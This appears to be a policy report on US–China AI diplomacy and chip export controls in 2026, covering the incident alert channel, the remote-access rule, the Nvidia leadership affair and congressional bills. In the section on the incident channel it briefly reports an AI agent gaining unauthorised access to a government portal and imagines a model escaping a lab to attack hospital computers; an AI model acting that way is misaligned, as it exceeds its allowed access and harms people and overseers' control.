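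In mid-September Bessent told Curi and Caputo (2026) of Axios that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. Bessent met He Lifeng in New York on the weekend before the summit. On Sunday 20 September he announced that he had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, Sedensky (2026) reported for the Associated Press. He compared it to other cross-border activity and said that the two leading AI powers needed to become more transparent. Chinese state media reported only that the two men had discussed AI issues. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

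### Washington: what the leaders said

Xi arrived on 23 September, while Americans were arguing over whether AI companies should slow down. A researcher had publicly resigned from Anthropic that month and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced a precautionary slowdown and called for stricter regulation, which he said would need cooperation between the United States and China. Sam Altman of OpenAI had also slowed his company's work.

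Trump had called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 24 September, the day of the summit, he wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this to mean that he still opposed guardrails. He argued that if American companies accepted new limits, Chinese ones would catch up.

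Xi sounded quite different, saying that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". He also proposed that they continue their dialogue and guard together against misuse of the technology. But he offered no specific limits for Trump to accept or reject. He named no capability that developers should avoid, no test that a model should pass and no system that China would stop building. The Chinese leadership and state-backed media had also dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" designed to give the United States the advantage. Trump's accusation was almost the same, with the countries reversed.

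### The SI Dialogue and the incident channel

Each government published its own list of results after the visit. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. The Chinese list is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), in which AI is the seventh of eight items.

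| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Second measure | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
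| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Agency in charge | None named | None named |

The White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound fake. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout, and on 29 September a spokesperson in Beijing still referred to a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Perhaps Xi agreed only that the Americans could use the new term. The difference matters little in practice, but the American term can mislead. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, whereas the administration means AI in general, including models already on sale.

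The two measures require little. The first obliges the governments to meet and exchange views, which either can do in full without changing how its companies build AI or how its armed forces use it. The second is an agreement to set up a channel, and the published wording does not require anyone to send a message through it.

Neither text covers any of the steps needed for one country to warn the other of an AI emergency and for the two to respond. If a model escaped from a Chinese laboratory and started breaking into hospital computers in Ohio, a timely warning would depend on the laboratory telling an official in Beijing, who would need to know that the case was serious enough to pass on, and to whom. Somebody in Washington would have to be available to receive the message, understand it and decide whether to believe it. The two sides would then need some idea of what happens next, such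 as whether the Americans could ask for technical details or expect the Chinese to shut the model down.

The hardest part is defining an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the White House had not defined the term, and Berkowitz (2026) wrote for Axios that it was also unclear what kinds of notification each side would give. Bessent's proposal in New York had at least specified incidents that could affect national security, but that test is still vague. For example, in June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. It is not obvious whether Washington should tell Beijing about such a case, which harmed neither the US nor China but showed what the same agent might do in China.

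Neither government is likely to use the channel to give notice of hacking by its own intelligence services, which is what Chinese officials feared from Mythos. The channel could still help with accidents and criminals, or let one side ask the other whether a strange event was intended. Even then, an honest report would reveal to a rival what the reporting country's models can do and where its safeguards failed.

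In mid-November, more than seven weeks after the announcement, Bessent was still saying the channel should let each government quickly alert the other when one of its own models caused serious trouble. Neither government had said publicly which officials would handle the alerts or how they would respond, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz reported that some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, but the comparison was premature.

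The administration also set limits on the dialogue. Kratsios wrote that the United States was committed to diplomacy on super intelligence but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and he rejected any "globalist scheme of control". His statement did little to encourage American negotiators to propose even a bilateral rule, such as one on testing models before release, though that would not strictly be global governance.

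Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said there were no specific new AI developments. His remark is blunter than the fact sheet but does not really contradict it. Bessent had proposed the notification idea to the Chinese several days before Trump and Xi met, and the leaders had agreed in May to a dialogue. The Washington summit added a name, a month for the next exchange and Beijing's public acceptance of the channel.

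### The Boards and two more months of truce

The trade results show how specific these governments can be when they want to. In Beijing the leaders had chartered a Board of Trade to manage commerce in "non-sensitive" goods and a Board of Investment to discuss investment questions. Both were operating by the end of the September visit. The Board of Trade had recommended better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction and started a working group on barriers to farm trade. A tariff cut of 10 percentage points, for example, would save importers on each side $3 billion a year. China also planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028.

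The AI talks and the Boards began at the same summit, but four months later, in September, the Board of Trade had a field of responsibility and a figure to work with, while the AI dialogue had neither. One reason is surely that tariffs are easier, since both sides know what a tariff is and customs officers can see whether it has changed. Another is that the trade teams had been negotiating for more than a year. The Boards did not openly address chip controls either. Greer suggested that the list of non-sensitive goods might include consumer and farm products, energy and medical devices. Advanced AI chips would presumably be the last to qualify.

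But specific promises did not always produce results. In May the White House announced that China would address shortages of rare earths and other minerals, but in September the two countries were still working on the shortages, "with the goal of ensuring shipment levels return to appropriate levels".

The leaders extended the trade truce by two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This moved the return of the American affiliates rule and China's rare-earth controls from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. The new date falls after the two meetings that Trump and Xi still planned for 2026, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November and then at the G20 in Florida.

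The Busan meeting had secured a one-year suspension, and the Washington meeting extended it by two months. A carmaker choosing its magnet suppliers for 2027 could count on the suspension only through January 10 of that year. The short extension kept pressure on both sides to continue negotiating and kept their threats usable. It also suited AI commitments poorly, because they would take years to carry out and the wider relationship now had a deadline only weeks after the next AI exchange.

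### How much had changed

The more hopeful observers mostly valued the mechanisms for communication between the two governments. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said after the New York talks that an AI risk notification mechanism would set a precedent that other countries might follow. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" through working-level contacts and crisis management. He was also referring to the two militaries, which had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) had written that AI was moving into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue between the two countries.

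Others found no agreed restraints. A news report carried by ChinaTechNews, *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), described the visit as "marked more by pomp than substance". Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition. "That makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together," she said.

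Kreps has the better explanation of the September text. Both countries could accept it and keep racing as fast as before, which is probably why they agreed to it so quickly. Chen and Wang are right that there was some progress. Unlike after the Geneva talks, the governments had publicly accepted a channel and committed to another exchange within about two months. But Chen called the mechanism an "initial outcome" when it was still an American proposal, and what the two sides published did not include an agreed definition of a frontier model, which had been Triolo's modest hope in July.

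## November 2026: new chip curbs, the Nvidia affair and the Shenzhen meeting

### Beijing drafts AI export controls of its own

Until autumn 2026, most of the export controls covered in this report that dealt directly with AI were American. On 16 October, about three weeks after Xi's visit to Washington, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the Commerce Ministry expected most AI technology to stay freely exportable and said one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

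Under the draft, a Chinese company would come under the controls if it sent a restricted model abroad, for example by installing it on servers in Brazil, but not if it let foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Chinese developers release many of their best models as free downloads, so the draft would probably restrict little of what foreigners use now. But ChinaTalk reported that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect, so the government will at least know what is being exported.

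Beijing may have wanted another control to bargain with, since suspending its rare-earth rules had worked so well in 2025, but there is no direct evidence of this. The new controls would also be weaker leverage than the old ones. American factories could not quickly replace Chinese magnets, while a company that loses access to a Chinese model can switch to an American one, though it may have to pay more.

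### Huang resigns

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive early on 12 November, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Reuters reported that he stepped down while facing allegations of extramarital affairs with an alleged Chinese spy and two Nvidia employees. Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive.

The affair became a matter of chip policy because a woman named in the reports had been an executive at Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that buys from Nvidia. A banner above The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* promoted another of the outlet's stories, which linked Huang's ties to her with more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. By 18 November, CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026) had described a "widening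 scandal" over advanced American chips reaching the country.

Chips can "reach China" through smuggling or rental. A smuggler ships a controlled chip to China, or to a Chinese company elsewhere, without the required licence, which is plainly illegal. In a rental, the chip might stay in Singapore while engineers in Shanghai use it over the internet. The legality of rentals was much less clear. A large sales figure does not show whether chips were smuggled or rented.

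### The rule on remote access

On Monday 16 November the Commerce Department moved to restrict remote rentals of advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which means it applies before the public has commented on it. It took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

Before then, Nvidia needed a licence to send advanced chips to China, or to a company headquartered there, wherever the chips were going. But a Malaysian company with no Chinese owner could buy Blackwell chips and rent them to ByteDance, which could train a model on them even though it could not have bought them itself.

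The new licence requirement depends on who uses the computing power. It applies when a seller knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to subsidiaries of such companies. Sellers and data centres have to look into who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

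"Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The H200's TPP is 15,832, so a data centre reaches the threshold with about 758 H200s, or with about 220 of the more powerful Blackwell B300s. Developers train leading models on many thousands of chips, so the threshold is low enough to catch any serious training project. Washington was licensing direct sales of up to 75,000 H200s to each approved Chinese buyer, which is about 99 times the threshold in processing power.

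The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked to work as one. This appears to let a Chinese company rent smaller amounts from many unconnected operators. That would be of little use for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could work for inference. BIS seems to have accepted this weakness, or at least to have cared more about training, which it names as the main activity the restrictions should hinder.

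If a data centre buys chips and later starts supplying Chinese customers above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point. Operators that were doing so before the rule must get one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future exports.

One large exemption covers commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product to show a user. ByteDance could therefore keep renting chips abroad to choose TikTok videos. But the same chips can train a language model, so the data centre's owner would need a way to know what its customer was running.

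BIS also extended the ordinary licence requirement for advanced chips to five countries where it sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS warned that it might punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to convince a foreign factory that their processors are not controlled AI chips.

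The rule repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced. The repeal also removed the only American export classification for AI model weights. Within five weeks, China had proposed to control the export of some models and the United States had dropped its own unused control on them. The two governments also treated remote use in opposite ways. Beijing loses little by letting foreigners query Chinese models through an app, because they never receive the model itself. A developer who rents American chips, however, gets nearly all the benefit of having them.

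BIS will review applications case by case, with no presumption of denial, so officials could approve a lot of renting without changing the rule if Trump wanted to offer Beijing something. It is also unclear how much of the earlier renting to Chinese companies was lawful. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about its legal status "significant but contestable".

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that China had been using such loopholes for years. China Money Network reported that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures unless the dispute was resolved.

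### Bessent, Lutnick and the authorship of the rule

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. This is fair as to timing, but the idea predated the scandal. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had already reported that the administration might share a draft with industry as soon as September. The scandal more likely affected when the rule came out. Around the time Huang resigned, The Information reported that Commerce was finalising the rule and that it could help the department answer its critics.

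The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, but its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. The Treasury does not normally review chip licences with Commerce. Six months earlier, in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told an interviewer that approving H200 sales was a matter for the Commerce Department.

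After the scandal, Bessent had spoken publicly about the Treasury's differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. On 20 November he played them down, telling CNBC that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions", according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. The wording of the announcement suggests that the Treasury and the National Security Council had taken the decision away from Lutnick. It is less clear whether Lutnick opposed the rule, since only days earlier people familiar with the process had said his department was finishing it. He may have wanted a different version, or wanted it issued later.

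Bessent negotiates the trade truce with China and leads the American side in the talks on AI risk, and his department has now helped write a chip control. Washington could more easily trade the control away, because the same person would be negotiating all three issues. But Bessent would also find it harder to tell the Chinese that chip controls are a separate subject, as the negotiators had agreed in September.

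Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that officials in Beijing saw divisions within the Trump administration as a cause of the new curbs. She thought this gave Xi more reason to protect his relationship with Trump, whom she called his "best option".

### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November, the day after the rule came out, Kress told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, Reuters reported. She said Nvidia had no current plans to ship more, but did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

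The new rule does not explain this, because it dealt with data centres outside China and left the licences for direct sales in place. A simpler explanation is that Beijing was not letting the chips in. About 600,000 H200s were already waiting in Hong Kong, and sending more would have tied up money for no obvious return. Nvidia may also have wanted to avoid selling to China during a scandal about chips ending up there.

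Kress also left the chips out of her revenue forecast. The omission is weak evidence, since Nvidia had left them out in August too and then sold $2.4 billion worth. Her statement that shipments had stopped is much stronger. The concession Trump had announced eleven months earlier was still legally in force, but Nvidia had stopped using it.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Xi met Trump at Shenzhen airport on 18 November, breaking with long custom. They held talks the next afternoon at a state guesthouse, during the Asia-Pacific summit. Beijing had responded to a new American curb with a threat, but still welcomed Trump warmly. In 2025 it had imposed its harshest rare-earth controls within ten days of the US affiliates rule.

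The Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) reproduces the Chinese government's official readout. The American account of the AI discussion came mainly from television interviews. Trump spoke to NBC on the day, as reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), and Bessent spoke to CNBC on his return.

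| Reported understanding | Who reported it | What the Chinese readout has |
|---|---|---|
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Trump | No guardrails |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Bessent | Xi's call to keep AI "always under human control", with no mention of the military |
| More cooperation on AI | Chinese readout | Separate remarks by Xi and Trump |
| An action plan | Chinese readout | A joint decision, about the relationship as a whole |

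The action plan is the only item that the readout presents as agreed by both sides. It is meant to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", Beijing's phrase for the whole relationship, and the readout does not link it to AI in particular. China Money Network wrote that the two sides had pledged more cooperation on AI, which slightly overstates the readout. In the readout, Xi says the countries should coordinate to prevent AI's security risks, and Trump lists "super intelligence" after farm products and energy as a field for cooperation.

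Trump described barely any agreement on guardrails. He said that he and Xi both thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but that they had not gone into what the minimum was. A guardrail could be a test before release, a ban on some use or a limit on computing power, and the two governments could easily have different ones in mind. Nothing Trump described requires companies in either country to change what they do.

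Bessent made a more substantial claim, that the leaders had agreed AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. He ranked this among the main achievements of the trip. Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent described the new understanding correctly, it extends to conventional war, where armed forces have far more immediate reasons to let machines act quickly.

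But his wording leaves gaps. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations. The narrower version would cover the launch of an invasion, but perhaps not a drone that picks its own target in a war already under way. Human involvement is also a weaker requirement than human control. An officer who approves a computer's list of 200 targets in five minutes is involved in the decision, even if the computer effectively made it. Bessent described no way for either country to check what the other was doing, and it is hard to think of one, since the same weapon can often run with or without a human in charge.

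The claim comes from Bessent, who runs the Treasury and has no authority over the armed forces. None of the four Chinese officials named in the readout leads the military, and the readout does not include his claim. In May, he had also announced an AI protocol that neither government included in its list of results. Xi's general statement about human control is compatible with what Bessent said, so the leaders may well have discussed it. But so far the public evidence shows only a shared sentiment, reported by one side, and not a rule that either military has received.

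On the same day, Trump warned that AI regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, Euronews reported in *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). According to BigGo Finance, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation meant to control or suppress the technology. He could oppose strict rules and still want a few minimum ones, but he had not defined that minimum, and his other remarks gave American officials little reason to propose anything demanding.

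It is unclear whether the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, the government talks promised in September, took place by November as planned. Neither the Chinese readout of 19 November nor Reuters' account of Bessent's interview the next day mentions a session. Bessent was expected to lead the American side and was listing the achievements of his trip, so he would probably have mentioned a recent session. The governments could still have met in the last ten days of the month, or could count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange of views.

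### Huang returns

Nvidia reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November, less than two weeks after he resigned. The board voted unanimously, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). *5 reasons Nvidia changed its mind about Jensen Huang* (Scribner, 2026) noted that the company had ruled out his return only days earlier. Huang's campaign to return had stumbled until the White House helped, according to *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid* (Associated Press, 2026).

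Trump said that Nvidia's board had asked him for an assurance on national security before bringing Huang back, and that Huang "did nothing wrong" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia’s board before Jensen Huang’s return*). He also gave the assurance publicly, saying that the government had "no reason to believe" the return posed any risk to national security (Lee, 2026, *Trump Applauds NVIDIA’s Decision to Reinstate Jensen Huang*). CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reported that administration officials had spent the weekend working on the plan to reinstate Huang, and that Trump had pushed for it because of worries about the economy. Nvidia's shares rose by about 30 per cent when the market opened (Combs, 2026, *Jensen Huang 'honoured to return' to Nvidia*).

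Combs also reported that an investigation was still going on, so Trump's assurance was a political judgement, not a finding that the allegations were false. It may still prove right. The assurance also matters for chip policy, because the president took part in deciding who runs a company whose sales to China depend on licences from his own administration. A week earlier, that administration had tightened the rules during a scandal about the same company's chips.

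Huang had lobbied for months to sell the H200 to China, so his return makes it somewhat more likely that Nvidia will start shipping the chips again, though Beijing could still refuse them.

### What was left for Miami

Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Most of the trade agenda was still unresolved. American officials had said before the Shenzhen trip that there would be no announcement on the Board of Trade, and there was none.

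Under the Board's proposal, each country would lower its tariffs on about $30 billion of imports from the other. Reports cite either that figure or the combined $60 billion. In November the governments were still choosing the goods and had not set a starting date.

Sources also disagree about the trade truce, which was due to expire on 10 January 2027. BigGo Finance reported that the leaders had agreed to maintain it. Reuters, which published two days later and had Bessent's account, reported that its future would be decided at the Miami meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) also described the tariff deal as unfinished. The Chinese readout does not mention the truce. Reuters's report is more reliable here. Trump and Xi may have promised each other to keep to the truce for now, but an extension needs a new end date, and there was no sign of one.

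Several deadlines fell close together around the meeting:

| Date | What was due |
|---|---|
| 27 November 2026 | End of China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |
| Mid-December 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Miami |
| 10 January 2027 | End of the truce, with the return of the US affiliates rule and China's rare-earth controls |
| 19 January 2027 | Last day for comments on the remote-access rule |
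| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving Chinese companies must have a licence |

The remote-access rule gave Beijing something new to ask for. China could offer to extend its suspensions on minerals if BIS approved rentals generously. Garcia Herrero expected Xi's officials to "negotiate night and day" with the friendlier parts of the administration before Miami. Congress also gave them reason to hurry. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told China Money Network that Democrats were signalling a push for strict chip controls once the new Congress took office in January.

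Bessent said he was approaching Miami with "a very realistic point of view". Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but did not expect summits to change the relationship much. Trump was more confident, telling Xi, "I think as long as you and I are in charge of things ..."

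## How Congress responded, 2025 to December 2026

Congress gave the president control over exports in 2018, and by late 2025 many members wanted some of it back. Few standalone bills pass Congress, so supporters of chip limits tried to attach them to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, and the president cannot veto one part without vetoing the whole bill. Each bill covers the coming fiscal year, so members settled the 2026 bill in December 2025 and were finishing the 2027 bill a year later.

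### The GAIN AI Act and the 2026 defence bill

The GAIN AI Act would have required Nvidia and AMD to offer their powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. If Nvidia had 10,000 chips to sell and American companies wanted 8,000, at most 2,000 could have gone to China.

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the GAIN AI Act, a bipartisan proposal to limit AI chip exports to China. The Senate easily approved it on 9 October 2025 as an amendment to its version of the defence bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025). Supporters pointed to the queues for chips. The advocacy group ARI noted in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* that in late 2024 customers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell output about 12 months ahead. Technology companies said the proposal would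 restrict competition and weaken innovation.

A rule like this has little effect on a chipmaker with enough chips for everybody, but it can amount to a ban during a shortage like the one at TSMC. Nvidia therefore had a lot to lose from the bill, even though it sounded fairly mild.

House and Senate negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the text that both chambers had to agree on, as Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported on 3 December. Both Nvidia and the White House had lobbied against the measure, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026). Trump announced the H200 sales on 8 December, so the White House had a good reason of its own to keep the measure out.

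The rest of the defence bill passed the House by 312 to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, and Trump signed it on 18 December. It limited American investment in Chinese technology, according to The Star's *Trump signs defence bill restricting investment in Chinese tech, military firms* (2025), so Trump was willing to sign some restrictions on China during the truce.

Senator Jim Banks says in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the H200 rule of January 2026 adopted the core principles of his GAIN AI Act. The rule does require exporters to certify that a sale will not delay American orders. But BIS wrote the rule, decides whether a certification is adequate, and can change the rule without Congress's approval. It later approved about ten Chinese buyers while American customers were still short of chips.

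### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump's H200 announcement. His committee passed it on 21 January by 42 votes to 2. Banks introduced a Senate version on 30 April with two other Republicans, Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts, and three Democrats, Elizabeth Warren, Jeanne Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto.

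The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) sorts data-centre chips into two groups. BIS could license exports of "covered" chips to China only after sending the application to two committees of Congress and waiting 30 days, or 60 in summer. It would have to refuse every licence for "restricted" chips, with no waiver for emergencies. A chip is restricted if its total processing performance (TPP) is 21,000 or more, the same threshold BIS set in January. It is also restricted if it first went on the market after 1 January 2026 and exceeds the much lower thresholds of 2023.

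The table applies the April text to particular chips.

| Chip | TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | Possible after notice to Congress |
| H200 | 15,832 | Possible after notice to Congress |
| A new chip launched in 2027 | 10,000 | Banned |
| B30A (weakened Blackwell) | about 27,000 | Banned |
| B300 (top Blackwell) | 54,000 | Banned |

The H20 is below the bill's processing thresholds, but the bill also covers any data-centre chip with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second or more, and the H20 has about 4,000. Nvidia had been able to sell the H20 because earlier export rules set no limit on memory bandwidth.

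Khawam interprets the stricter treatment of new chips as a way to stop companies from designing products to get around the rules. It would stop most such products, but a chip launched in 2027 that matched the H20's TPP of 2,368 and density of 2.9 would still be just under the old thresholds, so BIS could license it after notifying Congress.

For each licence for a covered chip, BIS would have to certify that the buyer has not supported China's military, intelligence or surveillance work and will not do so, and that the sale does not harm the American lead in total computing power. Officials could hardly certify the first point honestly for Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. The second would be difficult to certify for any large sale of H200s.

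### How much power would review give Congress?

Mast's version for the House defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33 Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida* (2026), adds that Congress may stop a licence by enacting a joint resolution during the 30 days. The Senate's April text has no such clause. The president can veto a joint resolution, as he can an ordinary bill, which limits the clause's importance.

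The model is the Arms Export Control Act, which has required notice to Congress of major weapons sales since 1976. Khawam reports that members have introduced about 300 resolutions against such sales, and none has ultimately blocked a sale. Congress has most of its influence earlier, when the State Department informally tells the committees about a planned sale. The department usually waits if a senior member objects, but no law requires it to. In February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion of arms sales to Israel despite a committee's objection.

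Khawam doubts that the same custom would develop for chips, since the bill is meant to restrain an administration that disagrees with it. That seems right for the H200, because Trump could wait out the 30 days and issue the licence. But the committees would know the buyer, the quantity and the conditions before the sale, whereas the public learned about the ten Chinese buyers from news reports. A president might decide against a large sale to Tencent to avoid the argument.

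More immediately, the April text would also have cancelled every existing licence for covered chips going to Chinese companies. BIS would then have had to refuse new applications until 14 days after the administration gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for staying ahead of China. Because the administration would have written the plan, it could have ended the freeze within weeks or let it run for years.

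Senators shortened the bill's ban on the strongest chips from two years to 18 months before adding the bill to their defence package in July, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item that Senator Jim Banks reposted. Banks's summary of the July version mentions the ban, the certifications and the strategy, but not the cancellation of existing licences. Negotiators may have dropped that part, or Banks may have chosen not to publicise it.

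He describes the bill as writing Trump's own policy into law, which makes it easier for Republicans to vote for it. The description is accurate for Blackwell, which Trump has kept out of China, but the April version went further than Trump's policy. For example, it would ban most new chips with a TPP below 21,000, which the January rule allowed.

### Tracking chips and controlling rentals

The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. Cotton leads the Senate bill, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar one 42–0 in March 2026. The Act would require sellers to be able to check that chips sent abroad are still where they should be, and to tell the government if anyone has diverted or tampered with them.

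The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33 Offered by Mr. Huizenga of Michigan* (2026), a version offered for the House defence bill, gives the Commerce Department a year to write the final rules. It allows several methods, including inspections and timed signals. With timed signals, a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore.

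Under the amendment, Commerce could not require a kill switch (a mechanism that shuts a chip down remotely) or any hardware changes for location checks. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they put American companies at an undue disadvantage to foreign rivals and certain other conditions were met. The checks could show that a chip had gone missing but would not recover or disable it.

A customer in Shanghai can remotely use a chip that stays in Malaysia, and location checks would not detect it. The Remote Access Security Act is meant to cover such use by extending export controls to rented computing power. It is not one of the three bills that leaders agreed to attach to the 2027 defence bill, but the package's version of the AI OVERWATCH Act reportedly includes remote-access language backed by Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican.

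The Commerce Department's November rule already restricts large rentals. A law would make those restrictions more secure, because lawyers dispute parts of the department's interpretation of its powers and a later administration could repeal the rule as quickly as this one issued it.

The third bill in the package, the MATCH Act, covers chipmaking equipment. Ricketts introduced it with the Republican Jim Risch and the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim. It would give allied countries 150 days to match American restrictions on its sale to China. If the Netherlands or Japan did not, the United States would apply its own controls to companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. An earlier version would have banned those companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened it to require American permission instead.

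### The 2027 defence bill

In July 2026 the three bills went into the manager's amendment, a large package of changes to the Senate defence bill that senior senators agree in advance. But on 14 July Democrats voted against starting debate on the bill, because they opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost. Their vote also held up the chip measures that many of them supported.

The bill was still stalled in September, when Xi came to Washington. On the day he arrived, Senate Democrats held a news conference to demand votes on the chip measures (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). Meanwhile, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the measures (Mills, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026).

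By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three bills and needed only the approval of Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Scott gave his approval on 3 December, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that this was the first time he had signalled support for the measures.

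Scott approved them shortly before opening a hearing with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang told him, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee had also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he failed to appear on 17 December.

The Nvidia affair probably helped win Scott over, and it made quietly removing the measures more embarrassing for leaders. But the measures already had support. The bills had entered the Senate package four months before Huang resigned, and the House committee votes came even earlier.

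As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the package or released its final text. The reported version would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to try to block licences for other advanced chips. Trump had not said publicly whether he would accept this.

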